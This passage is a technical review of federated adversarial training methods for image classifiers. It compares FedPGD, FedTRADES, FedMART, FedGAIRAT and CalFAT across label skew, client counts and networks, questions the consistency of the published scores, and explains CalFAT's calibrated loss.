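| FedGAIRAT | 50.4 / 26.3 / 23.8 | 56.1 / 29.0 / 26.0 | 60.6 / 29.7 / 24.8 |

FedGAIRAT leads on every measure at all three values, including AutoAttack, where it is 0.9 to 2.5 points ahead of the next method. FedPGD's AutoAttack lead at β = 0.1 is the exception. If GAIRAT's weighting made it consistently weak to AutoAttack on skewed clients, that weakness should also appear at the neighbouring values.

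As β rises from 0.05 to 0.3, natural accuracy rises by 9 to 14 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 3 to 6. Even at 0.3, FedPGD's natural accuracy is 20 points below its IID score. FedTRADES gains the most natural accuracy. Under PGD-20, it is level with FedPGD at 0.05 and 0.2, one point ahead at 0.3 and two points ahead on IID data. This fits the argument that label skew makes FedTRADES's KL target less useful, although a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

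Chen and colleagues write that all methods get rapidly worse as β falls, citing FedMART's drop in natural accuracy from 38.4% at β = 0.2 to 29.8% at 0.05. But FedMART scores only 25.7% at 0.1, and FedGAIRAT also has higher natural accuracy at 0.05 than at 0.1. The likely reason is that each value of β comes with a different random split, and some splits are easier than others. The split at 0.05 may happen to spread the classes more evenly than the one at 0.1, or give more images to the clients with the most varied data. If so, the choice of split alone can change a score by several points. Running each method on several splits per value would separate the effect of the split from that of β.

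### More clients

With 20 or more clients, FedGAIRAT falls from first to last in natural accuracy. These tests also use CIFAR-10, and each table cell shows the same three measures.

| Method | 20 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 29.4 / 18.2 / 14.2 | 27.7 / 17.0 / 11.9 | 23.9 / 15.4 / 10.8 |
| FedTRADES | 29.4 / 18.5 / 14.7 | 21.4 / 15.2 / 11.9 | 21.1 / 14.8 / 11.7 |
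| FedMART | 23.0 / 17.1 / 13.3 | 22.4 / 15.0 / 11.6 | 21.6 / 14.5 / 11.0 |
| FedGAIRAT | 22.7 / 17.0 / 13.8 | 20.8 / 14.7 / 11.8 | 19.3 / 14.2 / 11.3 |

Going from 5 to 20 clients lowers FedGAIRAT's natural accuracy from 48.42% to 22.74%, while FedPGD's drops from 46.96% to 29.38%. FedMART loses less than three points, but its accuracy was already low at 5 clients. FedPGD and FedTRADES are level at 20 clients, and FedPGD is 6 points ahead at 50.

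Part of the general decline could come from each client training less. Split among clients, the 50,000 images come to an average of 10,000 each with five clients, 2,500 with 20 and 500 with 100. With the same batch size and one local epoch, each client takes on average a quarter as many gradient steps per round with 20 clients as with five, and averaging the local models does not add their steps together. But this can't be the main reason for the drop at 20 clients, because CalFAT trains under the same conditions and loses only about four points of natural accuracy.

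FedGAIRAT's larger drop may come from how it weights images. When a model misclassifies most images, those images all get the same high weight. The weighting then does little except remove from training the images that the model already classifies correctly and robustly. Centralized training avoids this early on by using equal weights for a burn-in period, but a federated model with 23% accuracy after 150 rounds may never get past that early stage. With five clients, the global model is more accurate, so the weights can distinguish between images better. Running FedGAIRAT with 20 clients and equal weights for the first half of training would test this explanation.

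The AutoAttack scores are little help in judging which method is better with many clients. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, the four methods score between 10.8% and 11.7%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 10%, so none of the four is usefully robust at that scale. FedPGD has the lowest AutoAttack score, although it has the highest natural and PGD-20 accuracy.

### Larger networks

The choice of network affects how the methods rank as much as the number of clients does. The next table gives natural and PGD-20 accuracy for five clients at β = 0.1. The small network's scores come from the first version of the paper.

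| Method | Small network | VGG-8 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 47.2 / 26.5 | 62.2 / 34.9 | 65.5 / 30.0 |
| FedTRADES | 46.1 / 26.3 | 47.2 / 30.4 | 54.6 / 35.0 |
| FedMART | 25.7 / 18.2 | 43.3 / 30.2 | 52.1 / 33.2 |
| FedGAIRAT | 48.3 / 27.3 | 47.8 / 30.5 | 55.6 / 34.9 |

On VGG-8, FedPGD is the best of the four, leading by 14 points in natural accuracy and 4 under PGD-20. FedGAIRAT gains nothing in natural accuracy from the larger network, and FedTRADES gains only one point. On ResNet-18, FedPGD has the highest natural accuracy but the lowest PGD-20 accuracy, three to five points behind the others. A user who cares most about clean images would choose FedPGD there, while one who expects attacks would choose FedTRADES or FedGAIRAT, which are nearly equal.

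FedPGD's natural accuracy rises by three points when ResNet-18 replaces VGG-8, but its accuracy under PGD-20 falls by five. Every other method improves on both measures. Robust overfitting could explain the fall, since ResNet-18 has more capacity to memorise attacked training images and FedPGD has no penalty or weighting to counter this, although MixFAT also lacks both and its PGD-20 accuracy rises from 35.0% to 38.3%. Plotting FedPGD's robust accuracy by round would show whether it peaked early and then fell.

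Chen and colleagues don't report AutoAttack scores for VGG-8 or ResNet-18. This matters most for FedGAIRAT and FedMART, because the centralized tests in which GAIRAT and MART lost much of their accuracy under AutoAttack used networks at least as large as ResNet-18. The apparent advantage of FedGAIRAT and FedMART over FedPGD on ResNet-18 could disappear under the stricter AutoAttack.

### How reliable the scores are

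Chen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report very small standard deviations. On the standard CIFAR-10 test, FedPGD's is 0.16 points for natural accuracy and 0.18 under PGD-20, and FedMART's are just over 0.2. But they also report that the accuracy of every method except CalFAT oscillates strongly from round to round, which they attribute to differences between the local models. If accuracy swings by several points between rounds, the final accuracies of five independent runs should differ by a similar amount. Taking the best round of each run, or averaging over many rounds, would reduce the spread, but the paper doesn't describe such a step. The standard deviations may also leave out variation between data splits, if all five runs used the same split.

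The size of the test set adds further uncertainty. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a robust accuracy of about 27% has a standard error of 0.44 points as an estimate of accuracy on new images of the same kind. FedGAIRAT's lead over FedPGD under PGD-20 is 0.46 points, which could easily come from the choice of test images even if training were perfectly stable. FedMART's deficit of about 20 points in natural accuracy on the small network is far too large to explain this way.

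Some AutoAttack scores look wrong. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks, so a model should normally score lower under AutoAttack than under a single 20-step CW attack. At β = 0.05, however, FedGAIRAT scores 22.7% under CW and 23.8% under AutoAttack, and FedPGD scores 20.8% and 21.3%. FedGAIRAT also scores higher under AutoAttack than under CW on SVHN. This is possible, because AutoAttack doesn't include that exact CW attack, but it is unusual enough to cast doubt on how the team ran or recorded the AutoAttack tests.

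CalFAT's scores for the same three values of β are also inconsistent between the final paper's comparison of skew levels and its test of CalFAT's loss functions.

| CalFAT on CIFAR-10 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, comparison of skew levels | 29.50% | 29.35% | 30.96% |
| PGD-20, test of loss functions | 29.49% | 29.36% | 30.98% |
| AutoAttack, comparison of skew levels | 25.66% | 26.32% | 26.84% |
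| AutoAttack, test of loss functions | 20.35% | 22.96% | 23.21% |

The two sets of CalFAT results agree to within 0.02 points on PGD-20 and 0.03 on natural accuracy, so they probably describe the same models, but their AutoAttack scores differ by 3.4 to 5.3 points. The higher set appears beside the AutoAttack scores of the four methods, so whatever raised CalFAT's scores may have raised theirs too. An error of that size would be larger than FedGAIRAT's lead at each of these values.

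The choice of best baseline on SVHN also varies. FedGAIRAT is the best baseline by Chen and colleagues' scores, but they call FedTRADES the best when discussing the features learned on SVHN. *GEAR* (2022), a workshop paper on another federated method, also names FedTRADES. The team may have added FedGAIRAT to the comparison later, which could explain the difference.

Rerunning the benchmark would resolve most of these doubts, but the published instructions don't give enough detail to reproduce it exactly. The code page by Chen and colleagues documents six settings: the dataset, rounds, local epochs, learning rate, Dirichlet parameter and number of clients. It doesn't document how to select one of the four methods, set a KL weight or fix the random split.

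## Why published rankings disagree

Other researchers have tested some of the same local methods on skewed CIFAR-10 data, and their rankings differ from that of Chen and colleagues. FedMART comes last in the standard four-way test, but MART is the most robust method in another benchmark. FedTRADES is about level with FedPGD in the four-way test, but in a third benchmark TRADES is 14 points ahead of PGD training in natural accuracy. None of these other benchmarks includes FedGAIRAT, so its ranking comes only from Chen and colleagues.

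### Where MART ranks

Zhu and colleagues gave five clients the fixed split of CIFAR-10 with s = 2 and changed only the clients' local method.

| Local method | Natural | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 57.45% | 32.58% | 30.52% |
| TRADES | 64.00% | 31.64% | 28.95% |
| MART | 56.29% | 36.27% | 32.41% |

MART has the highest accuracy under both attacks and the lowest natural accuracy, while the reverse is true of TRADES. The order is the same when Zhu and colleagues replace FedAvg with slack aggregation, which gives more weight to clients with small adversarial loss. MART leads PGD training by 3.7 points under PGD-20 but by only 1.9 under CW. Its natural accuracy is only 1.2 points lower than PGD training's, compared with 21 points in the test by Chen and colleagues. The 1.2-point difference could be chance, since natural accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across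 repeated runs of the PGD baseline.

A later paper also contradicts FedMART's last place. *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which clients learn from a pre-trained model. It reruns three of the four methods as baselines, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, as Chen and colleagues do. Each cell gives natural, PGD-40 (40 steps) and AutoAttack accuracy.

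| Method | CIFAR-10, simple network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, simple network | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 26.4 / 19.0 / 17.5 | 28.8 / 19.5 / 17.2 | 53.4 / 21.8 / 18.4 | 45.6 / 19.8 / 17.8 |
| FedTRADES | 29.8 / 19.7 / 16.9 | 36.0 / 19.6 / 17.3 | 53.9 / 23.9 / 20.9 | 48.3 / 16.9 / 16.0 |
| FedMART | 28.2 / 19.6 / 17.7 | 35.3 / 20.2 / 17.8 | 53.6 / 24.8 / 19.4 | 46.6 / 16.1 / 14.1 |

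On CIFAR-10, FedMART scores higher than FedPGD on every measure with both networks, although its lead under AutoAttack is at most 0.6 points. With a simple network, FedMART's natural accuracy is 28.2%, close to the 25.7% that Chen and colleagues found, but FedPGD's is 26.4%, far below their 47.0%. The two benchmarks therefore disagree mainly about FedPGD. All three methods score below 18% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where giving every image the same label would score 10%, so this test is weak evidence for ranking them.

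### Where TRADES ranks

Zhang, Li and colleagues report the largest lead for TRADES. They combined five adversarial training methods with four federated optimisers. The methods were PGD training, TRADES, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), and AVMixup, which trains on mixed images with softened labels. The optimisers were FedAvg and three alternatives designed for clients that differ, FedProx, FedNova and Scaffold. For each combination, they report natural accuracy and the average accuracy under four attacks, FGSM, PGD, CW and MIM (BIM with momentum).

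| Local method | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID | FedProx, non-IID | FedNova, non-IID | Scaffold, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.0 / 32.0 | 46.8 / 26.8 | 48.0 / 27.5 | 47.0 / 26.5 | 42.4 / 27.2 |
| ALP | 62.8 / 31.8 | 56.2 / 28.8 | 55.8 / 29.1 | 55.8 / 29.2 | 48.3 / 26.6 |
| TRADES | 64.9 / 32.9 | 60.9 / 27.1 | 61.1 / 27.9 | 60.3 / 28.8 | 59.5 / 27.8 |
| MMA | 65.1 / 30.3 | 59.7 / 28.6 | 60.2 / 28.1 | 61.0 / 28.5 | 61.5 / 28.1 |
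| AVMixup | 66.1 / 32.3 | 61.2 / 28.6 | 61.5 / 28.3 | 62.0 / 28.1 | 61.9 / 28.8 |

On non-IID data, TRADES has 13 to 17 points higher natural accuracy than PGD training with every server optimiser, and 0.3 to 2.2 points higher average robust accuracy. TRADES, MMA and AVMixup are within 2.4 points of each other in natural accuracy for each optimiser. PGD training has the lowest natural accuracy in every column. One reason may be that its loss includes no clean images, whereas TRADES applies cross-entropy to all clean images and MMA applies it to the misclassified ones.

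On skewed data, Chen and colleagues measured 46.96% natural accuracy for FedPGD, close to the grid's 46.84%. Their FGSM, BIM, PGD-20 and CW scores average 26.6% robust accuracy, close to the grid's 26.8%. But they measured 46.06% natural accuracy for TRADES, compared with 60.94% in the grid. Harder data should have lowered both methods' scores, unless skew harms TRADES in particular. That is possible, because the KL target in TRADES comes from the client's own biased model.

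This explanation is insufficient because the two benchmarks also disagree on IID data. There, the natural accuracy of TRADES is 1.6 points below that of PGD training in the measurements by Chen and colleagues, but 7.0 points above it in the grid. The match between the FedPGD scores on skewed data is also partly a coincidence. FedPGD has 75.9% natural accuracy on IID data in one benchmark and 58.0% in the other, so the skew lowers it by 29 points in the first and 11 in the second.

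Different KL weights could explain part of the disagreement. In the IID test by Chen and colleagues, TRADES has slightly lower natural accuracy than FedPGD but is more robust, as one would expect from a large weight. In the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, TRADES gains 6.5 points of natural accuracy and loses 0.9 under PGD-20, which looks more like the effect of a small weight. Neither group reports the weight, and Zhang, Li and colleagues leave it out of their main text. But in the centralized tests from 2019, lowering the weight from 5 to 0.1 raised natural accuracy by less than ten points, so the weight alone probably can't explain a 15-point difference on skewed data.

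Zhang, Li and colleagues also report a second CIFAR-10 comparison that doesn't match their grid. With FedAvg on non-IID data, TRADES has 46.3% natural accuracy and PGD training only 15.3%, so TRADES leads by 31 points, compared with 14 in the grid. PGD training has 13.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Accuracy that is this low and barely changes under attack suggests that training failed, as it apparently did for FedPGD on SVHN in the four-way benchmark. The data may also differ between the two comparisons, because the second uses a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5 and Zhang, Li and colleagues don't state which split they used for the grid.

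Another test with the same Dirichlet parameter shows almost no difference between the two methods. Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation*, trained five clients on a tenth of CIFAR-10. FedTRADES reached 44.5% natural accuracy and FedPGD 43.3%, and their accuracies under PGD-40 and AutoAttack were within 0.1 points of each other. Every FedPGD and FedTRADES score in this comparison is a multiple of 0.02, as would happen if each were an average over five rounds on 1,000 test images. If the test set was that small, each natural accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the difference between the methods.

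The same paper reports natural accuracy on SVHN of 62.9% for FedPGD and 62.2% for FedTRADES, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 19.6% and 57.0%. The large lead Chen and colleagues found for FedTRADES therefore doesn't carry over to another set-up, which supports the view that their FedPGD model failed to train. Zhu and colleagues also trained a FedPGD model on SVHN without trouble and reached 91%, though with a perturbation bound of only 4/255.

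### How the protocols differ

These are the settings for the CIFAR-10 comparisons on skewed data. For Zhang, Li and colleagues, they refer to the grid.

| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zhang, Li and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues, 2024 | Qiao and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Dirichlet, 0.1 | Fixed shares, s = 2 | Not stated | Dirichlet, 0.5 | Dirichlet, 0.1 |
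| Clients | 5 | 5 | 100, of which 10 per round | 5 | – |
| Local epochs | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Rounds | 150 | 100 | – | 100 | 200 to 230 |
| Network | Small convolutional network | Network in Network | Larger convolutional network | Multi-layer convolutional network | Simple convolutional network or ResNet-18 |
| Attacks | FGSM, BIM, CW, PGD-20, AutoAttack | PGD-20, CW | Average of FGSM, MIM, PGD, CW | FGSM, BIM, PGD-40, PGD-100, Square, AutoAttack | FGSM, BIM, PGD-40, PGD-100, Square, AutoAttack |
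| Round reported | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mean of last five | Mean of last five |

The fixed split gives every client some images of every class, unlike the Dirichlet split of Chen and colleagues. MART and GAIRAT can only give extra weight to images that a client has, so under the fixed split they can do this for every class. The fixed split is also easier overall. Compared with IID data, it lowers the natural accuracy of PGD training by 12 points, from 69.4% to 57.5%, while the Dirichlet split lowers it by 29 points.

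The number of clients also affects results very differently from test to test. When Zhu and colleagues varied it from 10 to 50, the natural accuracy of PGD training stayed between 56.6% and 60.6%. In the Dirichlet test, that accuracy fell sharply as the number of clients rose from five to 20, and the order of the methods changed. A ranking measured with five clients may therefore hold for more clients under one data split but not under another.

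The amount of training varies between studies by a factor of about 100. Zhu and colleagues train clients for ten local epochs in each of 100 rounds, so the clients process about 50 million attacked images. The total is 7.5 million for Chen and colleagues and about half a million for the 2024 test by Qiao and colleagues, which uses a tenth of the data. This difference could matter for MART, because its weight singles out difficult images only once the model classifies most images correctly. With PGD training, Zhu and colleagues' clients classified 59% to 80% of their attacked training images correctly, whereas FedMART's global model in the four-way benchmark misclassified most clean test images. However, when Zhu and colleagues cut the local epochs from ten to one, natural and PGD-20 accuracy with PGD training changed by less than a point. They did not repeat this test with MART or TRADES.

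Changing only the network can reverse a ranking. In the 2025 results on CIFAR-100, FedPGD has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the three methods with ResNet-18 and the lowest with the simple network. These figures need some caution, though, because the simple network scores twice as high on 100 classes as on ten. Its 53% natural accuracy with PGD training is also far above the 36% that Zhu and colleagues obtained by training a ResNet-18 centrally on the same dataset.

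Papers that name the same network may use different designs. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) applies the same centralized adversarial training to a customised ResNet-18 and to the official version. On CIFAR-10, the customised network reached 78.7% natural accuracy and 65.4% under FGSM, while the official one reached 70.2% and 44.8%. The gap under FGSM is more than 20 points, which is larger than most differences between local methods, so two papers' results for "ResNet-18" may not be comparable.

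The choice of attack matters most when methods are close. In the second comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, on IID data, TRADES is 0.9 points ahead of PGD training under FGSM, but PGD training is ahead under each of the four stronger attacks, by 0.6 points under PGD-20 and 5.4 under CW. Averaging over several attacks hides such reversals, and including FGSM in the average makes a model look more robust than it is. Transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a different model, are a separate test. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* compares its own defence with plain FAT under such attacks, so those results don't help rank the local losses.

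The choice of which round to report could affect rankings more than any of these factors. When clients trained on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy of PGD training under attack fell 13.1 points from the best epoch to the last, more than three times MART's lead over PGD training in their comparison. Their accuracy tables probably come from the best round or close to it. If the 32.58% for PGD training were the last-round score, the best round would be about 46%, well above the 38% they measured for centralized training. Qiao and colleagues instead average the last five rounds, which lowers the scores of methods that peak early. If one local method loses less robustness late in training than another, the two ways of reporting can produce opposite rankings.

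### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines. Zhu and colleagues recommend raising the strength of slack aggregation until accuracy starts to drop, and vary it by dataset and optimiser. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried five KL weights for their method, DBFAT, and chose the best one for each dataset. In 2025, Qiao and colleagues chose the balance between their two loss terms separately for each dataset. They also gave each client a large pre-trained robust network to learn from, which the baselines did not have.

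A new method's advantage tends to shrink when other researchers test it. CalFAT's natural accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 was 17.7 points above FedPGD's in the original paper. In the 2025 tests with the same Dirichlet parameter, it was 3.4 points higher with ResNet-18 and 0.4 points lower with the simple network. DBFAT was 12.6 points ahead of PGD training under AutoAttack in its own paper, but its lead was between −0.6 and +0.1 points in the three CIFAR-10 tests by Qiao and colleagues. The advantages may have shrunk because the original researchers tuned their method more than its rivals, or because later researchers tuned it too little.

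This bias mainly affects comparisons between a new method and its baselines. Chen and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour FedPGD over FedMART, but a shared learning rate can still suit one better than the other. FedMART has larger gradients, FedTRADES depends on its KL weight, and FedGAIRAT may need a burn-in period, so using the same settings for all four can favour some over others.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

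A fair comparison would give all four methods the same clients, the same images on each client, and the same network code and starting parameters. It would also fix the number of clients per round, the local epochs, the aggregation rule, and the training attack's perturbation bound and number of steps. The methods need slightly different amounts of computation, so the results should include training time.

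Each method should have the same tuning budget, even if the chosen settings differ. Each could have the same number of trial runs to select its learning rate and its own parameters, using validation images kept out of the final test. The best round should also be chosen using those images, because choosing it by test accuracy inflates the score. Reporting the last round as well would show how much robustness each method loses late in training.

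Comparisons should test TRADES and MART with several KL weights. A single weight gives only one compromise between natural and robust accuracy, so a method can look more accurate than FedPGD because its weight is low. Testing several weights makes it possible to compare robust accuracy between models with the same natural accuracy. The final test should use AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and report accuracy by class, since an average can hide complete failure on a minority class.

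The comparison should change one condition at a time. Running four methods on two kinds of split and two networks, with five random partitions for each combination, would take 80 training runs before any tuning. Using the same five partitions for every method would show whether a lead of one or two points persists across partitions.

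## Label skew, diverging local models and calibrated losses

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, skewed labels lower FedPGD's natural accuracy by 29 points. They attribute this to clients holding the classes in different proportions, which makes the best prediction for the same image differ between clients. Their models therefore diverge during training, and more data doesn't correct this. CalFAT, their own method, changes the loss so that the same predictions can be best for every client.

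### Why the correct answer differs between clients

Suppose a blurry image could show class A or class B, and such images are twice as common within A as within B. The probability that this one shows A also depends on how common A is. For client i, Bayes' rule gives:

$$p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p_i(y)}{\sum_{l} p(x \mid l)\,p_i(l)}$$

Under label skew, $p(x \mid y)$ is the same for all clients, but the class frequency $p_i(y)$ differs. For example, with two classes, A and B, an image may be twice as likely under A as under B. If 90% of a client's images belong to A, the correct probability of A for this image is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.95. If only 10% do, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18. On balanced data it is 0.67, so a model that gives the correct probability for either client's data is wrong for a balanced test set.

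Lemma 1 of the CalFAT paper generalises this. If two clients, i and u, have different class frequencies, and the same images can occur in every class, then their correct probabilities differ for at least one image and class. The proof assumes instead that the probabilities are equal for every image and class. Cancelling $p(x \mid y)$ then leaves $p_i(x)/p_i(y) = p_u(x)/p_u(y)$. Integrating over all images gives $1/p_i(y) = 1/p_u(y)$, which contradicts the premise that the frequencies differ. If one client has no images of a class, its correct probability for that class is zero while the other client's is positive.

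The lemma depends on classes being able to produce the same images. If A and B never overlapped, the class of every image would be certain, and two clients that held both classes would agree regardless of how many images of each they had. Few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous to a person, but many attacked ones are hard for the network to classify. Even on IID data, FedPGD classifies only 42% of test images correctly under PGD-20. Class frequencies may therefore affect the predicted class on far more images in adversarial training than in ordinary training, though the lemma doesn't cover this.

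Proposition 1 turns the disagreement about answers into a distance between models. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal $p_i(y \mid x)$. Let $\theta_i^*$ be the parameters that produce exactly those probabilities for client i. Minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation, which approaches $\theta_i^*$ as the client's data grows. Chen and colleagues measure the spread of the m local models by their sample variance:

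$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\|\theta_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j\Big\|^2$$

$s^2$ is the squared client drift, summed over the clients and divided by $m - 1$. The proposition states that $s^2$ converges with probability one to the nonzero variance of the $\theta_i^*$. Collecting more images with the same skew lets each client estimate its own $\theta_i^*$ more precisely, but it does not bring these values closer together.

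### What one local epoch does to each client

To show the effect on real clients, Chen and colleagues started all five from the same well-trained model, let each train for one epoch, and tested the local models class by class on CIFAR-10. The results for client 1 follow its label counts closely:

| Class | Images on client 1 | Natural accuracy, FedGAIRAT | Natural accuracy, CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
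| Ships (class 8) | 2,028 | 96.56% | 89.02% |
| Airplanes | 1,117 | 47.45% | 56.61% |
| Trucks | 919 | 27.30% | 54.09% |
| Frogs | 302 | 16.91% | 52.02% |
| Cars | 30 | 0% | 88.06% |
| Horses | 16 | 0% | 74.03% |
| Cats | 5 | 0% | 27.66% |
| Dogs | 1 | 0% | 65.16% |
| Birds | 0 | 0% | 54.41% |
| Deer | 0 | 0% | 37.67% |

With FedGAIRAT, the client's model classifies almost every ship correctly but scores 0% on six classes. The other clients show the same pattern. On every client, the model scores below 5% on each class with fewer than 300 images. Several hundred images aren't always enough either. Client 4 has 378 cars and 4,081 trucks, and its model recognises 0.61% of cars and 99.72% of trucks.

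Averaged over the ten classes, the local models compare as follows:

| Client | Natural, FedGAIRAT | Natural, CalFAT | PGD-20, FedGAIRAT | PGD-20, CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.82% | 59.87% | 13.65% | 28.11% |
| 2 | 24.87% | 56.94% | 17.53% | 28.32% |
| 3 | 29.23% | 56.60% | 18.52% | 26.61% |
| 4 | 16.33% | 58.52% | 14.22% | 28.12% |
| 5 | 14.97% | 61.03% | 11.60% | 24.39% |

Client 1 has no birds in its data, so CalFAT's 54% on birds must come from the starting model. The experiment therefore measures how much a client forgets in one epoch, and gives little evidence about how well it learns a rare class. Chen and colleagues don't specify which method trained the starting model. If it was CalFAT, FedGAIRAT had to continue from a model trained with a different loss, which could exaggerate the difference between the two methods.

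FedGAIRAT's global model reached 48% natural accuracy in the main test, while its local models reached only 15% to 29% here. Averaging evidently restores many classes that individual clients have lost.

### From diverging models to oscillating accuracy

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that differences between local models cause the strong swings in accuracy from round to round, but they don't report $s^2$ during training.

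The link is plausible. If the models were linear in their parameters, averaging the parameters would average the logits, and opposite biases could cancel. In the blurry-image example, the two clients' log-odds for A are ln 18 and −ln 4.5. Their average is ln 2, which corresponds to the balanced probability of 0.67. Deep networks aren't linear, so averaging five models that each recognise a few classes can produce a global model that favours whichever classes had the largest updates that round. In the next round, clients that hold the neglected classes have large losses on them, so their updates strongly favour those classes. The global model may then favour them too, and its accuracy swings between rounds.

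However, distance between the local models isn't enough to make the global model oscillate. Take two clients with a single parameter θ, whose losses are lowest at +1 and −1, and suppose that local training removes 90% of the distance to a client's own minimum. Starting from a global value of 0.8, the clients reach 0.98 and −0.82, which the server averages to 0.08. The next average is 0.008. The local models stay 1.8 apart in every round, yet the global model converges smoothly to zero. Oscillation needs something else too, such as updates that overshoot, the non-linearity of the network, or random differences between batches. Plotting $s^2$ and the accuracy of each class by round would show whether large distances come before the swings.

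### The calibrated loss

CalFAT relies on the fact that only the class frequencies in Bayes' rule differ between clients, and each client can count its own. The network therefore only has to learn the part that all clients share. Chen and colleagues write $p(x \mid y)$ as $\exp(f^y(x))$, where $f^y(x)$ is the network's logit for class y, and estimate the frequencies by:

$$\pi_i^y = \frac{n_i^y}{n_i} + \delta$$

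Here $n_i^y$ is the number of images of class y on client i, $n_i$ is the client's total, and δ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Substituting both into Bayes' rule gives a softmax over the logits plus the log-frequencies. The negative logarithm of the true class's probability is the calibrated cross-entropy, which the client computes on the attacked image $\tilde{x}$:

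$$\ell_{\mathrm{CCE}} = -\ln \frac{\exp\big(f^y(\tilde{x}) + \ln \pi_i^y\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(f^l(\tilde{x}) + \ln \pi_i^l\big)}$$

The client adds the log-frequencies only during training. For the blurry image, once each client adds its own log-frequencies, logits that differ by ln 2 give the correct probabilities of 0.95 on the first client and 0.18 on the second. One network can therefore fit both clients. The same logits give 0.67 at test time, without the log-frequencies. According to Proposition 2, $s^2$ converges to zero with this loss.

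CalFAT also calibrates the attack. It searches for the perturbation that most increases the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked predictions, after adding the log-frequencies to both. This is the FedTRADES attack with calibrated predictions, but CalFAT then trains on the true label. One client's update is:

```
input: global model θ, the client's own images and labels, constant δ
π   ← share of each class in the client's data, plus δ
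θ_k ← θ
repeat for E local epochs:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        p  ← softmax(logits of θ_k on x + log π)
        x' ← x + a little noise
        repeat 10 times:
            q  ← softmax(logits of θ_k on x' + log π)
            g  ← gradient of −Σ p · log q with respect to x'
            x' ← x' + (2/255) · sign(g)
            x' ← clip every value of x' to within 8/255 of x
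        loss ← mean of −log softmax(logits of θ_k on x' + log π)[y]
        θ_k  ← θ_k − η · gradient of loss with respect to θ_k
send θ_k to the server
```

The search needs the noise for the same reason as in FedTRADES.

### How calibration changes the gradients

Adding log-frequencies during training gives the majority class a higher score, so the network doesn't have to learn the bias. For example, a client might have 90 images of class A and 10 of class B, and a network that gives both classes equal logits on every image. Ordinary cross-entropy is then 0.69 for each image, while the calibrated loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for an A image and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 for a B image.

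With ordinary cross-entropy, each image raises its true class's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other class's logit by 0.5. The 90 A images raise A's logit by 45 in total and the 10 B images lower it by 5, so training favours A. With the calibrated loss, each A image changes the logits by 0.1 and each B image by 0.9. Both totals are then 9, so the logits stay equal.

Calibration also reduces how much the images of other classes lower a minority class's score. In the earlier invented example, the attacked prediction for the majority-class image gives its true class 0.4 and a rival class 0.5. If the rival is a minority class with 100 images on the client, and the other two classes have 4,600 each, FedPGD lowers the rival's score with a strength of 0.5 and the calibrated loss with a strength of only 0.02. Over the 4,600 images of that majority class, the totals are 2,300 for FedPGD and 98 with calibration.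 If the minority class's own 100 images resemble the minority-class image in the example, they raise its score by 95 in FedPGD and by 100 with calibration. The downward push is therefore about 24 times as strong as the upward push in FedPGD, while the two almost cancel with calibration.

For a class the client doesn't hold, π equals δ, so the client's images hardly lower that class's score. The local model mostly keeps what the global model had learned about that class, which fits client 1's accuracy on birds.

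### Gains on skewed data

Chen and colleagues added the calibrated loss to four existing methods on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They also tried LogitAdj and RoBal, two corrections from centralized training on imbalanced data. Each cell gives natural and PGD-20 accuracy.

| Method | No correction | LogitAdj | RoBal | Calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFAT | 53.35 / 26.27 | 57.53 / 27.65 | 58.25 / 27.86 | 60.23 / 28.67 |
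| FedPGD | 46.96 / 26.74 | 59.79 / 28.84 | 61.48 / 29.51 | 63.91 / 30.72 |
| FedTRADES | 46.06 / 26.31 | 58.26 / 27.92 | 59.25 / 28.63 | 63.12 / 30.27 |
| FedMART | 25.67 / 18.10 | 42.01 / 24.92 | 44.26 / 25.57 | 48.85 / 27.19 |

Calibrating the loss raises FedPGD's natural accuracy by 17 points and its accuracy under the PGD-20 attack by 4. For FedMART, the gains are 23 and 9 points. The complete CalFAT method reaches 64.69% natural accuracy and 31.12% under PGD-20, less than a point above FedPGD with the calibrated loss. Almost all of CalFAT's improvement over FedPGD therefore comes from calibration, and its different attack adds little.

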